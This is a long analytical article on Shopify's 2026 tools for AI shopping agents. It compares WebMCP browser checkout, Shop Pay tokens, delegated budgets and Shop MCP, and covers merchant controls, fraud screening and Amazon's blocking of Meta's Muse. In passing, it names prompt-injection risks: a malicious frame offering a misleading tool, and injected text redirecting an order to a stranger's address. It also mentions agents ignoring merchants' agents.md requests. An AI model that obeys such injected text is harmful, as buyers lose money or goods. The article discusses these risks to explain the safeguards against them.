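Shopify published an engineering account of both launches on 1 December, nearly four months after the storefront tools appeared. In it, Yoav Weiss argues that even if better models improve browser automation, using such a model to click through a shop is like mowing a lawn with a jet engine. With structured tools, a simpler model might be enough, perhaps one that runs on the shopper's device.

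If the model ran entirely on a laptop, the buyer's name, address and purchases would not have to go to an AI company's servers, which would be a larger gain for shoppers than saving 17 seconds. But the published benchmark results do not show how well a small model handles the tools. A model that can fill in a checkout correctly may also still be too weak to choose the right product or resist prompt injection.

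Shopify's checkout can already signal to an agent when the buyer has to act, but WebMCP still lacked a reliable signal from the buyer to the checkout. In October, Weiss listed how to get "an explicit signal from the human user" among the questions WebMCP's developers still had to answer. With such a signal, Shopify's page could check for the buyer's permission itself instead of relying on the agent's developer to ask for it.

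Developers can use a test kit from Google's Chrome team to check whether a language model on its own chooses the right tool. They cannot run the same tests on complete agents, which include the instructions and security checks that companies such as OpenAI add to their models. Those additions can slow an agent down or make it stop before a purchase. Shopify's 60 successes may therefore not be repeated in the products shoppers use, and merchants have no standard way to find out.

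The developers had made more progress on who may offer tools. A web page can contain frames from other companies, such as advertisements or payment forms, and a malicious frame could try to offer the agent a misleading tool. Weiss reports that they decided to let each site choose which frames may register tools, using an existing browser mechanism called Permissions Policy. They also agreed that WebMCP should serve agents built into the browser, installed as extensions or running inside a page. They were still working on letting tools declare the format of their results.

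When an agent calls a WebMCP tool, the site can tell that the shopper is using an agent, which can affect how the shopper is treated. Apple's WebKit team regards agents as assistive technology, like screen readers, and thinks sites should not be able to detect them, partly because a site could treat people who use them worse. Weiss replies that sites can already do this with bot detection, and worries more about shops blocking real customers because their agents do not behave like people. He hopes that Web Bot Auth will let trusted agents identify themselves. That would help shoppers whose agents keep running into human-verification buttons, but it would also make it easier for shops that dislike agents to recognise them.

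## What merchants gained and what was decided for them

On 21 September 2026, a week before Shopify launched its checkout tools, people who sent Meta's agent Muse to Amazon began to see a notice calling it an "unauthorized AI agent". According to McSaveney, Tobi Lütke wrote the same day that Shopify was "partnering deeply with Muse to enable agentic checkout with Shop Pay". The block may have started some hours earlier, since Bishop (2026) reported it late on 20 September, Seattle time, in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

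### Why Amazon blocked Muse and Shopify welcomed it

Amazon complained that Meta had not told it Muse was coming, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to store customers' credentials. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse and that Meta declined. In an earlier dispute with the AI company Perplexity over its Comet browser, Amazon said that an app that shops for people on another company's site should "operate openly" and accept that company's refusal to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

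Meta responded that Muse runs on a virtual machine in Meta's cloud and that a separate secure store keeps the user's passwords hidden from the AI model. TechSpot thinks Amazon's account partly contradicts this, but both could be true, because Meta's systems can hold a password that the model never reads, and Amazon may object to Meta holding it at all.

Amazon also has money at stake. Its advertising business brings in $68.6 billion a year, close to 10% of its revenue, and much of that income depends on people looking at sponsored listings. In the mock-store trials described earlier, agents were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored". Amazon's principle fits poorly with its own "buy-for-me" feature, too. In January 2026, independent retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through it without asking them.

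Shopify has less to lose because it earns most of its money from merchants' subscriptions and processing their payments, so an order from an agent is worth about as much to it as one from a person. An order through Shop Pay is worth more to Shopify than one through a rival's wallet.

As Amazon blocked Muse that autumn, it also went back to court against Perplexity, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It accused the company of telling a federal appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon was also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI.

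By late November, though, Amazon was negotiating with Meta. Herrera (2026), in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*, named advertising and search as the main issues. The companies had held several rounds of talks, and both chief executives would have to approve any deal, according to Faisal (2026), in *Amazon and Meta in Talks to Let Muse Shop Again*. They had yet to settle how Muse would present Amazon's search results and how advertising would work. These commercial issues suggest that security was never Amazon's only objection.

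### How Muse pays at Shopify stores

Meta's launch announcement for Muse covered two wallets, Shop Pay and Stripe's Link, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp*. RetailBoss' *Shopify Connects Its Product Catalog With Meta’s Muse AI Agent* describes how Muse searches Shopify Catalog, a database of Shopify merchants' products, and how the buyer can pay with Shop Pay in the Muse app.

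That description does not specify which of Shopify's interfaces carries the payment. It was probably the server route, Checkout MCP, at least at first, because the purchase takes place inside Meta's app and the browser tools exist only on a merchant's checkout page. Shopify also announced the partnership a week before those tools appeared. But Muse visits websites from its machine in the cloud too, so it could use the browser tools on some stores.

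If Muse does use the server route, it has permission to complete checkouts, which smaller developers struggle to get. The developers of Gratos, a gifting service, had code that worked up to the last step, and their checkouts seemed ready to complete, but Shopify's system would not place the orders. They asked for help in a forum thread, *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?* A browser agent does not need this permission because it works in a session the buyer has already opened.

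Shopify has made merchants' products available through Meta by default since 8 September, but merchants can withdraw their catalogue, according to Vaizle's *Shopify Adds Meta as an AI Commerce Channel in Agentic Storefronts*. They can also choose whether customers complete the purchase on Meta or in the merchant's own store. Lütke's "all Shopify stores" therefore describes which stores received the offer, and some merchants may have declined part of it.

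### What stays with the merchant

A browser agent's order goes through the merchant's own checkout. Shopify runs the checkout's usual validation in the buyer's session, so a first-order discount code should fail on a later order for an agent as it would for a person. The merchant sets the delivery options and prices, and any product suggestions at checkout still appear on the page. Merchants who had hoped to sell through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT would have given up much of this.

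The merchant also remains the merchant of record, so it handles returns and refunds and pays for them. Each order gives the merchant the buyer's name, email address and delivery address, so it can send shipping updates and, if the buyer agrees, marketing. A marketplace such as Amazon keeps most of that contact for itself.

The shop's branding, which Weiss also counts among the benefits of co-browsing, matters only if the buyer looks at the tab. A buyer who approves a sweater in a chat window while the agent works in a cloud browser may never see the branding.

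The shop's own text matters more in such a sale. By late November, the storefront tools included `ask_business`, which answers an agent's questions about returns, shipping or opening hours. The tool uses the store's own question-answering service if there is one. Otherwise, according to Shopify, it answers from the store's published policies and FAQ pages. If a shop shortened its return period but forgot to update the page, an agent could promise customers the old terms.

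Merchants can also add their own tools. Blend Commerce points out that Shopify's standard set lets an agent use the shop but does little to help the buyer decide what to buy. It suggests tools that find the right size, check whether a part fits something the customer already owns, or work out how much of a product they need. The agency sells this kind of work to merchants, but a cycling shop's own tool could give an agent information that a generic search tool lacks, such as which brake pads fit which wheels.

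### The sales figures

Shopify's figures for AI orders show fast growth from an unknown starting point. In November 2025, the company told investors that orders from AI sources had grown 11-fold since January, while visits had grown sevenfold. If the two figures cover the same visitors, orders per visit rose by more than half (11 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.57). In September 2026, Greg Jarboe reported a later figure, a 15-fold increase in AI orders.

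Neither multiple comes with a number of orders. If total orders stayed the same, a 15-fold increase could take AI sources from 0.01% of orders to 0.15%, or from 1% to 15%. A merchant would need to know roughly what the starting share was to decide how much work to put into agents.

The figures also include sales where a chatbot recommends a product and a person then buys it in the ordinary way. They don't separate out browser agents.

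Shopify advertises that Shop Pay raises conversion, the share of shoppers who complete their purchase, by up to 50% compared with guest checkout. The figure comes from a 2023 study by a large consulting firm that Shopify does not name. If 40 out of 100 guests completed a purchase, a 50% increase would mean that 60 out of 100 Shop Pay users did.

The "up to" figure is a best case, and the comparison favours Shop Pay. People who have saved their card with Shopify have usually bought from Shopify stores before, while guests include people who are only checking the delivery cost, so some of the difference would exist even if Shop Pay saved nobody any time.

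Shopify also reports from the same study that offering Shop Pay raises conversion late in the purchase by 5%, even when the buyer doesn't use it. Differences between regular Shop Pay users and guests distort this figure less. But the increase may come from buyers' trust in a familiar button, which matters little to an agent placing an order through a tool.

Both Shop Pay figures are for people shopping for themselves, who benefit largely from not having to type an address and card number. An agent can type a guest's address in moments, so the advantage of Shop Pay for agents is almost entirely that the saved card lets them place the order. Without a saved card, the agent has to wait for the buyer to come back and pay, and some buyers won't.

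### Switched on, with no switch at checkout

Shopify switched on the tools, first on storefronts and then at checkout, without giving merchants a choice. In mid-October, McSaveney found no documented way to turn them off.

That was still largely true at the end of November. The only off switch Shopify describes is the `webMcp` setting, which developers of Hydrogen storefronts can change to `false`. It applies to the storefront, but Hydrogen merchants still use Shopify's checkout. The documentation gives no equivalent for stores with standard themes or for any merchant's checkout page.

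The other controls are either too weak or too blunt:

- A merchant can rewrite the store's agents.md file to ask agents to stay away from the checkout, but an agent can ignore it.
- A merchant can turn off Shop Pay in the store's payment settings. Agents could then no longer pay with a saved card, but neither could human customers. The agent would still have tools for changing the address and delivery option.

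Shopify has a reasonable defence of this default. A browser agent can read an ordinary page and click its buttons, so without the tools, agents would still use the merchant's site, but more slowly and with more mistakes. The tools also restrict agents in ways that simulated clicks do not. For example, an agent cannot use them to enter a new card.

But merchants could have had a choice without losing these benefits. Shopify lets them decide whether purchases complete on Meta, and PayPal makes its browser-agent checkout optional. An on/off setting would let a shop test its checkout apps before agents start using them, or keep the tools off during a limited product release, when speed mainly helps resellers.

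One early episode shows how a change to every store at once can disrupt merchants' sites. In July 2026, before the storefront announcement, Shopify began adding a small script to stores to load the tools. The script created three variables, named `d`, `n` and `s`, in a space that all of a page's scripts share. Browsers won't run a script that tries to declare one of those names again in certain ways, and automatically shortened code routinely uses one-letter names. In *Injected WebMCP loader leaks globals* (2026), a post on Shopify's developer forum, opal complained that the change had disabled a script that makes pages load faster, and that Shopify had given no notice and no way to opt out. A reply promised a fix "very shortly".

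The fault affected only stores whose scripts used the same names in the same way, and opal's shop slowed somewhat but could still make sales. But the merchant had to trace the problem to a feature Shopify had not yet announced. A similar mistake on the checkout page could lose merchants sales, although Shopify controls far more of the code there and should find conflicts sooner.

### Pop-ups, upsells and lost credit

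Online shops deliberately interrupt visitors with discounts for joining a mailing list, prize wheels and suggestions for related products. McSaveney warns that an agent will either ignore these interruptions or get stuck on them. When an agent adds a product, the cart drawer still opens and shows any offer the merchant has put in it.

A stalled agent can lose the shop a sale, and one that skips every offer makes the sale smaller. If one customer in ten pays $4 for gift wrapping, the offer brings in an average of 40 cents per order. When agents never mention it, the shop loses that average on each order they place, unless the buyer sees the offer on the page. Amazon has a similar problem with sponsored listings, on a larger scale.

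Some interruptions have to stay, such as an alcohol shop's age check, which the buyer must complete. A merchant can find the other interruptions by turning on WebMCP testing in Chrome and watching where an agent stops. Moving a newsletter form from a pop-up to the bottom of the page would remove an obstacle for agents, and quite a few human customers would appreciate it too.

Agents also make it harder to tell which advertising works. A shop's analytics software usually credits a sale to the link that brought the visitor there. If a shopper clicks an Instagram ad and then asks an agent to finish the purchase, Instagram should still get the credit. But if the agent chose the shop and opened it directly, the software may record the visit as if someone had typed in the address.

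The checkout tools don't solve this, because `update_checkout` ignores attribution. But Shopify lets an agent include marketing attribution in a link to a prepared cart or checkout, and Vaizle reports that merchants can see in their Shopify admin pages how sales through Meta are performing. A merchant could therefore have good data on Muse's in-app sales and very poor data on sales through browser agents, even if the browser agents sold more.

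### Fraud screening and disputes

Fraud checks look for signs that the person paying is not the cardholder. Common signs include an IP address far from the billing address, an unfamiliar device, mismatched card details and several failed payments in a row.

An agent in the buyer's own browser leaves many of these signals intact, because the order comes from the buyer's usual laptop and home connection. Orders from an agent in a cloud browser come instead from a data centre, perhaps hundreds of miles from the buyer, and many unrelated customers may share the same few IP addresses. This can look to a fraud filter like a thief working through a list of stolen cards.

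Shop Pay gives Shopify other information. The buyer has logged in, often with a code sent to their phone, and had already saved the card. Shopify may also have years of orders on the account. This should make a saved-card order safer than a guest order with a new card, whether a person or an agent operates the page. A merchant who adds a separate fraud app may still see only the data-centre address and cancel a good order.

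If a buyer disputes an order, the merchant can lose the payment, the goods and a fee, which is typically $15 for US stores using Shopify Payments. For the $86.10 sweater in the earlier example, the payment and fee would total $101.10, plus the cost of shipping. The law on orders the buyer never approved is unsettled, and the agent's developer may hold the best evidence.

Shopify already carries part of this risk in the United States through Shopify Protect, which reimburses merchants for disputes over fraudulent or unrecognised charges on eligible Shop Pay orders. A buyer who disowns an agent's order would often report the charge as fraudulent or unrecognised. If Shopify treats agents' orders like any others, eligible merchants face less risk from careless agents than merchants elsewhere. The programme does not cover disputes over an agent ordering the wrong item, such as a green sweater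 when the customer wanted a blue one.

### Web Bot Auth and the agents that shops want

Amazon's complaint that Muse did not identify itself has a technical remedy. Software can already announce its name in a web request, but anyone can copy a name. Web Bot Auth, which the security company Cloudflare proposed in 2025, adds a cryptographic signature that an impostor cannot forge. It works as follows:

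1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a standard address on its own website.
2. The operator's software signs its requests with the private key. Each signed request states where to find the public key, which parts of the request the signature covers and when it expires.
3. The shop, or the security company that protects it, fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid one proves that the request came from someone holding the operator's private key.
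4. The shop decides whether to let the request through, slow it down or refuse it.

The signature identifies the company behind the agent, but it doesn't identify the buyer or prove that the buyer agreed to a purchase. It works better for cloud browsers than local ones because a cloud operator can keep its private key on its own servers, while a key built into a program on millions of laptops would soon leak. A local agent would have to get signatures from its operator's servers or use a separate key for each installation.

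Shopify ties an agent's access to how the agent identifies itself, so Shopify decides before its merchants do which agents can reach their shops. A merchant that would welcome orders from a small, unsigned agent can receive them only if Shopify's rules allow that agent in.

Many bot defences screen visitors by their internet address, browser details and movement through the page, without checking for a signature, and require suspicious ones to prove they are human. Even an honest shopping agent fails this test because it isn't human, works quickly and may connect from a data centre.

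In October 2026, Walmart's human-verification button blocked Muse, although Walmart was one of the agent's partners. A Walmart spokesperson said the blocks were not intentional, according to McSaveney. Evidently, a company can sign a partnership without changing its bot filter's rules, even when it has far more engineers than a typical Shopify merchant.

A shop's bot defences must check signatures, and someone has to decide which agent operators to admit. Otherwise the defences will treat a signed request from a welcome agent like a request from a scraper. Shopify can do both for the parts of a store it runs, but a merchant who has added a separate bot-blocking service must also change that service's settings.

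### Dependence on Shop Pay

The browser tools can complete a purchase only with a card saved in Shop Pay, so a developer who wants finished orders has a reason to prefer shops that accept it. Those shops then get more of the agents' business. To accept Shop Pay, a Shopify merchant has to use Shopify Payments. Customers' saved cards and logins belong to Shopify's wallet, so a merchant who later leaves Shopify can take the order history but not the cards and logins.

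Merchants already had a financial reason to choose Shopify Payments. Those who use another provider generally pay Shopify an extra fee of up to 2% of each sale, depending on their plan. At 2%, the fee on an $86.10 order is $1.72. With the browser tools, they also lose some sales because the agent has to stop and wait for the buyer. Merchants in countries without Shopify Payments can't avoid these losses by switching.

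Hardly any merchants will change payment provider because of browser agents if very few orders come through them. But if agents become a common way to shop, the choice of wallet could matter as much as a shop's place in Google's search results does now.

Shopify responds to this worry by saying that merchants keep the customer relationship and that sites on other software can now add Shop Pay too. In October, Shopify launched Shop MCP, which gives agents access to more than a billion products and lets them pay in stores outside Shopify's platform, according to Radar Digital's *Shopify launches Shop MCP for purchases with AI agents* (2026).

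A retailer can move off Shopify's store software and still accept Shop Pay, which largely addresses the fear of being stuck with that software. The retailer would have to build its own checkout tools for browser agents, because Shopify's tools are part of Shopify's own page. The option does little to address the fear of depending on the wallet, since every outside store that adds Shop Pay gives buyers another reason to save their cards in the wallet and makes it harder for the remaining merchants to do without it.

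Competition from other wallets is a better safeguard. Muse can also pay with Stripe's Link or a single-use card that Link issues, so a merchant without Shop Pay can still receive orders from Muse. On a Shopify checkout, however, the browser tools cannot enter that card, and Shopify's rules for developers prohibit the agent from typing it into the page.

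## Autumn 2026: Shop Pay tokens and spending budgets for agents outside the buyer's browser

An agent on a server has no open browser tab where the buyer is logged in to Shop Pay, so it needs another way to charge the wallet. Shopify's *Shop Pay payment handler specification*, dated 25 August 2026, provides a credential for this called the Shop Token. Shop Pay issues the token to the platform (the company or app behind the agent). The merchant then redeems it with Shop Pay, so the agent never needs the card number.

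This route is a useful benchmark for the browser tools, which rely on the agent's developer to get the buyer's permission. With one type of Shop Token, Shop Pay itself compares the order with the one the buyer confirmed and refuses payment if they differ. Shopify specified this check about a month before it launched the browser tools, which do not appear to have one.

### Where a Shop Token works

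A Shop Token draws on the payment methods in the buyer's wallet, which can be a card, an instalment plan or Shop Cash (Shopify's reward balance). One purchase can use Shop Cash for part of the price and a card for the rest.

Shopify automatically lists Shop Pay as a payment option for its own merchants, while merchants on other software have to register first. Availability also depends on the buyer's country, the currency, the contents of the cart and the merchant's settings, and it can change during checkout. If the buyer switches the delivery address from Ohio to France, the store may stop offering Shop Pay, and a token the platform already holds would then not work there. Shopify therefore tells platforms to check the latest version of the checkout after every significant change.

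### Confirming a purchase in the Shop Pay element

The first way to get a Shop Token is for the platform to embed a piece of Shop Pay, called the Shop Pay element, in its own checkout page. A purchase then goes as follows:

1. The platform prepares the order and displays the element.
2. The buyer confirms the purchase in the wallet.
3. The element gives the platform a Shop Token for that checkout.
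4. The platform sends the token, unchanged, to the merchant with a request to place the order.
5. Before the merchant charges the buyer, Shop Pay compares the checkout's ID, currency, destination, total and payment instrument with what the buyer confirmed.

The token works once, for one checkout, and expires if the platform waits too long to use it. A buyer who orders a sweater from one shop and boots from another can confirm both together, but the platform receives a separate token for each shop.

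In the earlier sweater example, the comparison in the last step would make Shop Pay refuse the token because the total had risen from $86.10 to $95.10, even if the agent missed the increase. Shop Pay would also refuse the token if injected text led the agent to send the sweater to a stranger's address after the buyer had confirmed.

Shopify's list of compared details does not include the items being bought. If an agent could swap a blue sweater for a green one at the same price within the same checkout, all five details would still match. Shop Pay may compare more than Shopify lists, but the check as published protects the buyer's money and address better than their choice of items.

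### Linking the wallet once

Identity linking, the second way to get a Shop Token, lets a buyer authorise the platform once instead of confirming each purchase in the element, which may suit someone who shops through the same agent every week. It uses OAuth 2.0, the standard behind "Sign in with Google" buttons, and UCP's *Identity linking* requires the user's explicit consent during that process.

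Shopify's *Create a buyer-linked token* shows how the platform turns one login into access at many stores:

1. The platform sends the buyer to Shop's login page with a list of the permissions it wants. The buyer approves them, and the platform receives an access token.
2. When the buyer wants something from a particular store, the platform exchanges that access token for a signed grant. The grant works once, at that store only, and expires after 60 seconds.
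3. The store's login system accepts the grant and returns a new token, which identifies both the agent and the buyer for 60 minutes.

The buyer takes part only in the first step. When the 60 minutes are up, the platform repeats the other two steps without the buyer. Both exchanges use the platform's secret, so Shopify tells developers to run them on a server and never in browser code.

If the permissions include the wallet, the store's checkout lists the buyer's saved payment methods. Shopify's sample shows a card nicknamed "Travel card" with its brand, issuing bank, expiry date and last four digits, which is a little more detail than the browser tools seem to return. The platform selects the card by its identifier, as in the browser.

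These tokens can pay for many purchases, so a stolen one is more dangerous than a stolen token from the element. Shopify limits the risk by tying each token to one buyer and one platform, and by requiring the platform to present a current access token with it. But Shopify describes the five-part comparison only for tokens from the element. With a linked wallet, the buyer may not have confirmed a particular order, so there may be nothing to compare.

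### Delegated budgets

An agent with a linked wallet can pay without further approval only if the buyer also sets a delegated budget, and only until that budget runs out.

Shopify gives a sample budget with a limit of 80272 and a remaining amount of 40136, both in the currency's smallest unit. In dollars, that is a monthly limit of $802.72 with $401.36 left. If the agent places an order that comes to $89.00 in total, it can go ahead, and the budget falls to:

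$401.36 − $89.00 = $312.36

A $450.00 order would be well under the monthly limit but would exceed the remaining $401.36 by $48.64. The agent would have to get the buyer's approval or wait for the budget to renew.

Shopify does not say what stops an agent that tries to overspend. Shop Pay most likely does, because it keeps the running total and the merchant has to redeem the payment there.

A budget limits how much an agent can spend, but not what it buys. A malfunctioning agent could spend the whole $401.36 on sweaters in one afternoon, then another $802.72 after the budget renews. At $802.72 a month, the budget allows $9,632.64 of spending over a year, which buyers may not consider when they set a monthly limit.

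Even so, the budget is safer than the browser tools in one respect, because it limits what a linked agent can spend if it skips the confirmation. When a browser agent makes the same mistake, only the card and the bank limit the size of the order.

### What happens in the Shop app

For personal agents such as Hermes, buyers set a weekly, monthly or total budget in the Shop app. A total budget would suit a one-off job, such as spending $200 on a child's birthday party. The payment handler specification supports only monthly renewal, and Shopify does not explain how the other two types would appear to platforms that follow it.

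The agent first tries the card the buyer used last, then any other valid card in the wallet. If the buyer last used a company card, the agent could charge a personal purchase to it.

Shopify also warns buyers that they are responsible for what the agent buys, and that disputing a purchase might fail. The agent accepts each store's return policy on the buyer's behalf. Shopify suggests telling the agent not to buy from stores that refuse returns, but this helps only if the agent retains the instruction. The warning describes how Shopify treats these orders, and consumer law may give buyers more protection.

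Rinaldi Johnson's *Shop* sets out the instructions that Hermes loads when someone asks it to shop. They are stricter than the budget requires. Before completing any order, Hermes must confirm the item, quantity, price, address, delivery method and total with the user. It must also show certain warnings word for word, such as a notice that a sale is final.

Under the same instructions, the agent should offer a budget "so I can complete checkouts without asking each time", which is hard to reconcile with the rule to confirm every order. One reading is that the agent should still ask whether the user wants the item, but not ask again for permission to charge the card. A model could easily interpret the instructions differently, and users who accept that offer would probably expect fewer questions.

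The command for placing an order requires the agent to add the `--confirm` flag. This guards against placing an order by accident while preparing one. The flag is weak evidence that the buyer approved the order, because the agent adds it itself.

Rinaldi Johnson also says that if the user has a budget but the store does not accept payments from Shop's agents, the agent should look for similar products elsewhere. The merchant could lose the sale without knowing that an agent had been ready to pay.

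### Single approvals and bank challenges

A buyer can also approve a single purchase without setting a budget or using the element on the platform's page. Shopify calls this a payment approval. The buyer approves the purchase through Shop, and the platform includes the approval's identifier when it asks the merchant to place the order. This would suit the $450.00 order above, since the buyer could approve it from anywhere. Shopify does not list the details that Shop Pay compares in this case, so it is unclear whether the check is as thorough as the element's.

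The buyer's bank can still ask for a 3-D Secure challenge despite these permissions. In that case, the merchant accepts the agent's request but returns the status `complete_in_progress` and a web address for the challenge. The platform must show that page to the buyer, which Shopify's Checkout Kit can do for it. If the platform's software does not support the feature, the merchant escalates the checkout and the buyer finishes on the merchant's page.

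Some orders will therefore wait, even when the buyer has set a budget. An agent that finds concert merchandise at midnight can be well within its budget and still lose the item because nobody responds to the bank until morning.

### Shop MCP

In August 2026, Shop MCP was only a search service. Shopify's *Shop MCP* describes a single tool that returned up to 30 products with links to the merchants' pages. On 13 October, Shopify relaunched the service to "Add shopping and Shop Pay checkout to any agent", according to its changelog.

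The new version has 17 tools, according to Radar Digital. An agent can check prices and stock, build a cart, start a payment and track the order. Developers no longer need an individual agreement with Shopify, and basic product searches do not require an API key, the password that normally identifies a developer's software. According to EconoTimes, Shopify told developers that shoppers often abandoned checkout in the earlier flow, which sent them to the merchant's website to pay.

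Logging in to Shop is optional at checkout. It gives shoppers access to saved addresses, Shop Pay, past orders and delivery tracking. Whether or not they log in, they must approve the amount and the payment method before the order goes through.

The two reports differ on where this happens. EconoTimes says the checkout opens at the merchant's store, while Radar Digital describes payment without leaving the assistant. Both could be right if the assistant displays the merchant's checkout inside its own window.

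At stores outside Shopify, the buyer authorises the purchase in the Shop app, and the agent receives the details of a single-use card, which it enters in the retailer's checkout. This is an exception to the rule that the agent never handles a card number. The card has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the virtual cards that agents used before. Radar Digital does not report whether it is capped at the amount the buyer approved. Without a cap, the agent could spend more than that amount.

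Shop MCP cannot yet notify an agent when a purchase goes through, so the agent has to keep checking. This is inconvenient for developers and could leave a buyer waiting for confirmation.

### Which agents may complete an order from a server

Checkout MCP, the direct connection to a merchant's checkout, is much less open. Shopify's *Auth and rate limiting* sorts agents by how they identify themselves. Anonymous agents can search and build carts, and agents that sign their requests can also prepare checkouts. To place an order, an agent needs an access token from Shopify's developer dashboard, and Shopify must have added permission to complete purchases. (This access token identifies the agent's software and is separate from the Shop Token that pays.)

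Developers spent much of the autumn trying to learn how to get that permission. In the forum thread *How can a Token-tier UCP client obtain permission to call complete_checkout?*, Manil Uppal reproduced the problem that the gifting service Gratos had reported. Shopify's system rejected an agent's request to complete a $20.54 order at a live store and returned an instruction to send the buyer to the store instead.

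A Shopify employee confirmed in the thread that the agent needs the permission and the merchant must have the agent's sales channel enabled. Shopify has to approve an agent for direct checkout before merchants can enable it. It does this case by case, with no public application form or waiting list. Agents without approval have to send the buyer a link or embed the merchant's checkout.

Access to the wallet is also restricted. A developer who wanted to use one-time Shop Pay payments wrote in *Looking for Shop Pay delegated payment client_id for UCP* that Shopify's support team had told them self-service registration was not open. In late October, people were still starting threads on Shopify's developer forum about requests for wallet access that had ended in "access_denied". These posts show that a developer could follow the published specification correctly and still be unable to use it,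 though they over-represent people with problems, since companies that Shopify has approved have little reason to post.

Glance, which puts AI shopping on Android lock screens, is one such company. It planned to use monthly Shop budgets and had built everything up to the final step, but Shopify's system rejected its attempts to place orders. CartAI reported that its browser agents were already completing Shopify orders and that it wanted to move to the server route when it could. It did not say how the agents operated the page. CartAI's experience suggests why developers might start with the browser, which needs no such approval, even though Shopify recommends the server.

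Gratos also asked whether it could pay with a token from a card network. The Shopify employee replied that Checkout MCP's card option accepts only card tokens issued by Shopify, and pointed to Shop Pay as the documented alternative.

Individuals have an easier path because Shopify directs personal agents to the Shop skill, which can link a wallet and complete checkouts. A hobbyist running Hermes at home may be able to do what Glance could not. The skill is for personal use only, and its terms prohibit services that act on an account unless the account holder is actively directing the agent.

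Shopify applies a similar idea to agents with an access token. Each request to a store has to include the buyer's IP address. Shopify warns that requests will fail if, for example, they come from a scheduled job that runs when no buyer is present. An agent that tried to place a monthly coffee order at 3 a.m. would have this problem even with budget left. The address is weak evidence that anyone is paying attention, because an agent on the buyer's own computer could supply a valid one while the buyer was asleep.

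### The routes compared

| Route | Where the agent runs | What it holds | When the buyer approves | Who checks the approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout WebMCP | In the buyer's browser, locally or in the cloud | No payment credential, only the use of a logged-in session | After seeing the final order | The agent's developer |
| Shop Pay element | In the platform's app or site | A Shop Token for one checkout | On each purchase, in the wallet | Shop Pay, against five details of the checkout |
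| Linked wallet with a budget | On the platform's server, or on the buyer's device for a personal agent | Reusable access to the wallet | In advance, by setting the budget | Probably Shop Pay for the amount; the agent for the choice of items |
| Linked wallet with a single approval | On the platform's server | Wallet access and the approval's identifier | On that purchase, through Shop | Shop Pay, though the details it compares are unclear |
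| Shop MCP | In any compatible assistant | Single-use card details for stores outside Shopify | On each purchase, with the amount and payment method | Shopify, by a method the reports do not describe |
| Checkout MCP with a link | On the platform's server | A link to the prepared checkout | When paying on the merchant's page | The merchant's checkout |

The link in the last row opens the buyer's checkout with their details in it, so Shopify tells developers in its Universal Commerce Protocol guidance to share the link only with that buyer and keep it out of logs.

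The element and the browser tools both suit purchases where the buyer is available to review the final order. The main difference is in protection against agent errors after the buyer agrees. The element stops the payment if the total or address changes, but in the browser the agent has to catch the change itself.

Shopify could probably narrow that gap. The buyer has already logged in to Shop Pay in the same tab, and the checkout page has the total and the address. Shop Pay could show a confirmation prompt there, record what the buyer confirmed and compare it with the order before charging the card. But the buyer would have to confirm on Shop Pay's screen instead of in the chat, which would make the browser route slower and less useful for an agent working in the background.
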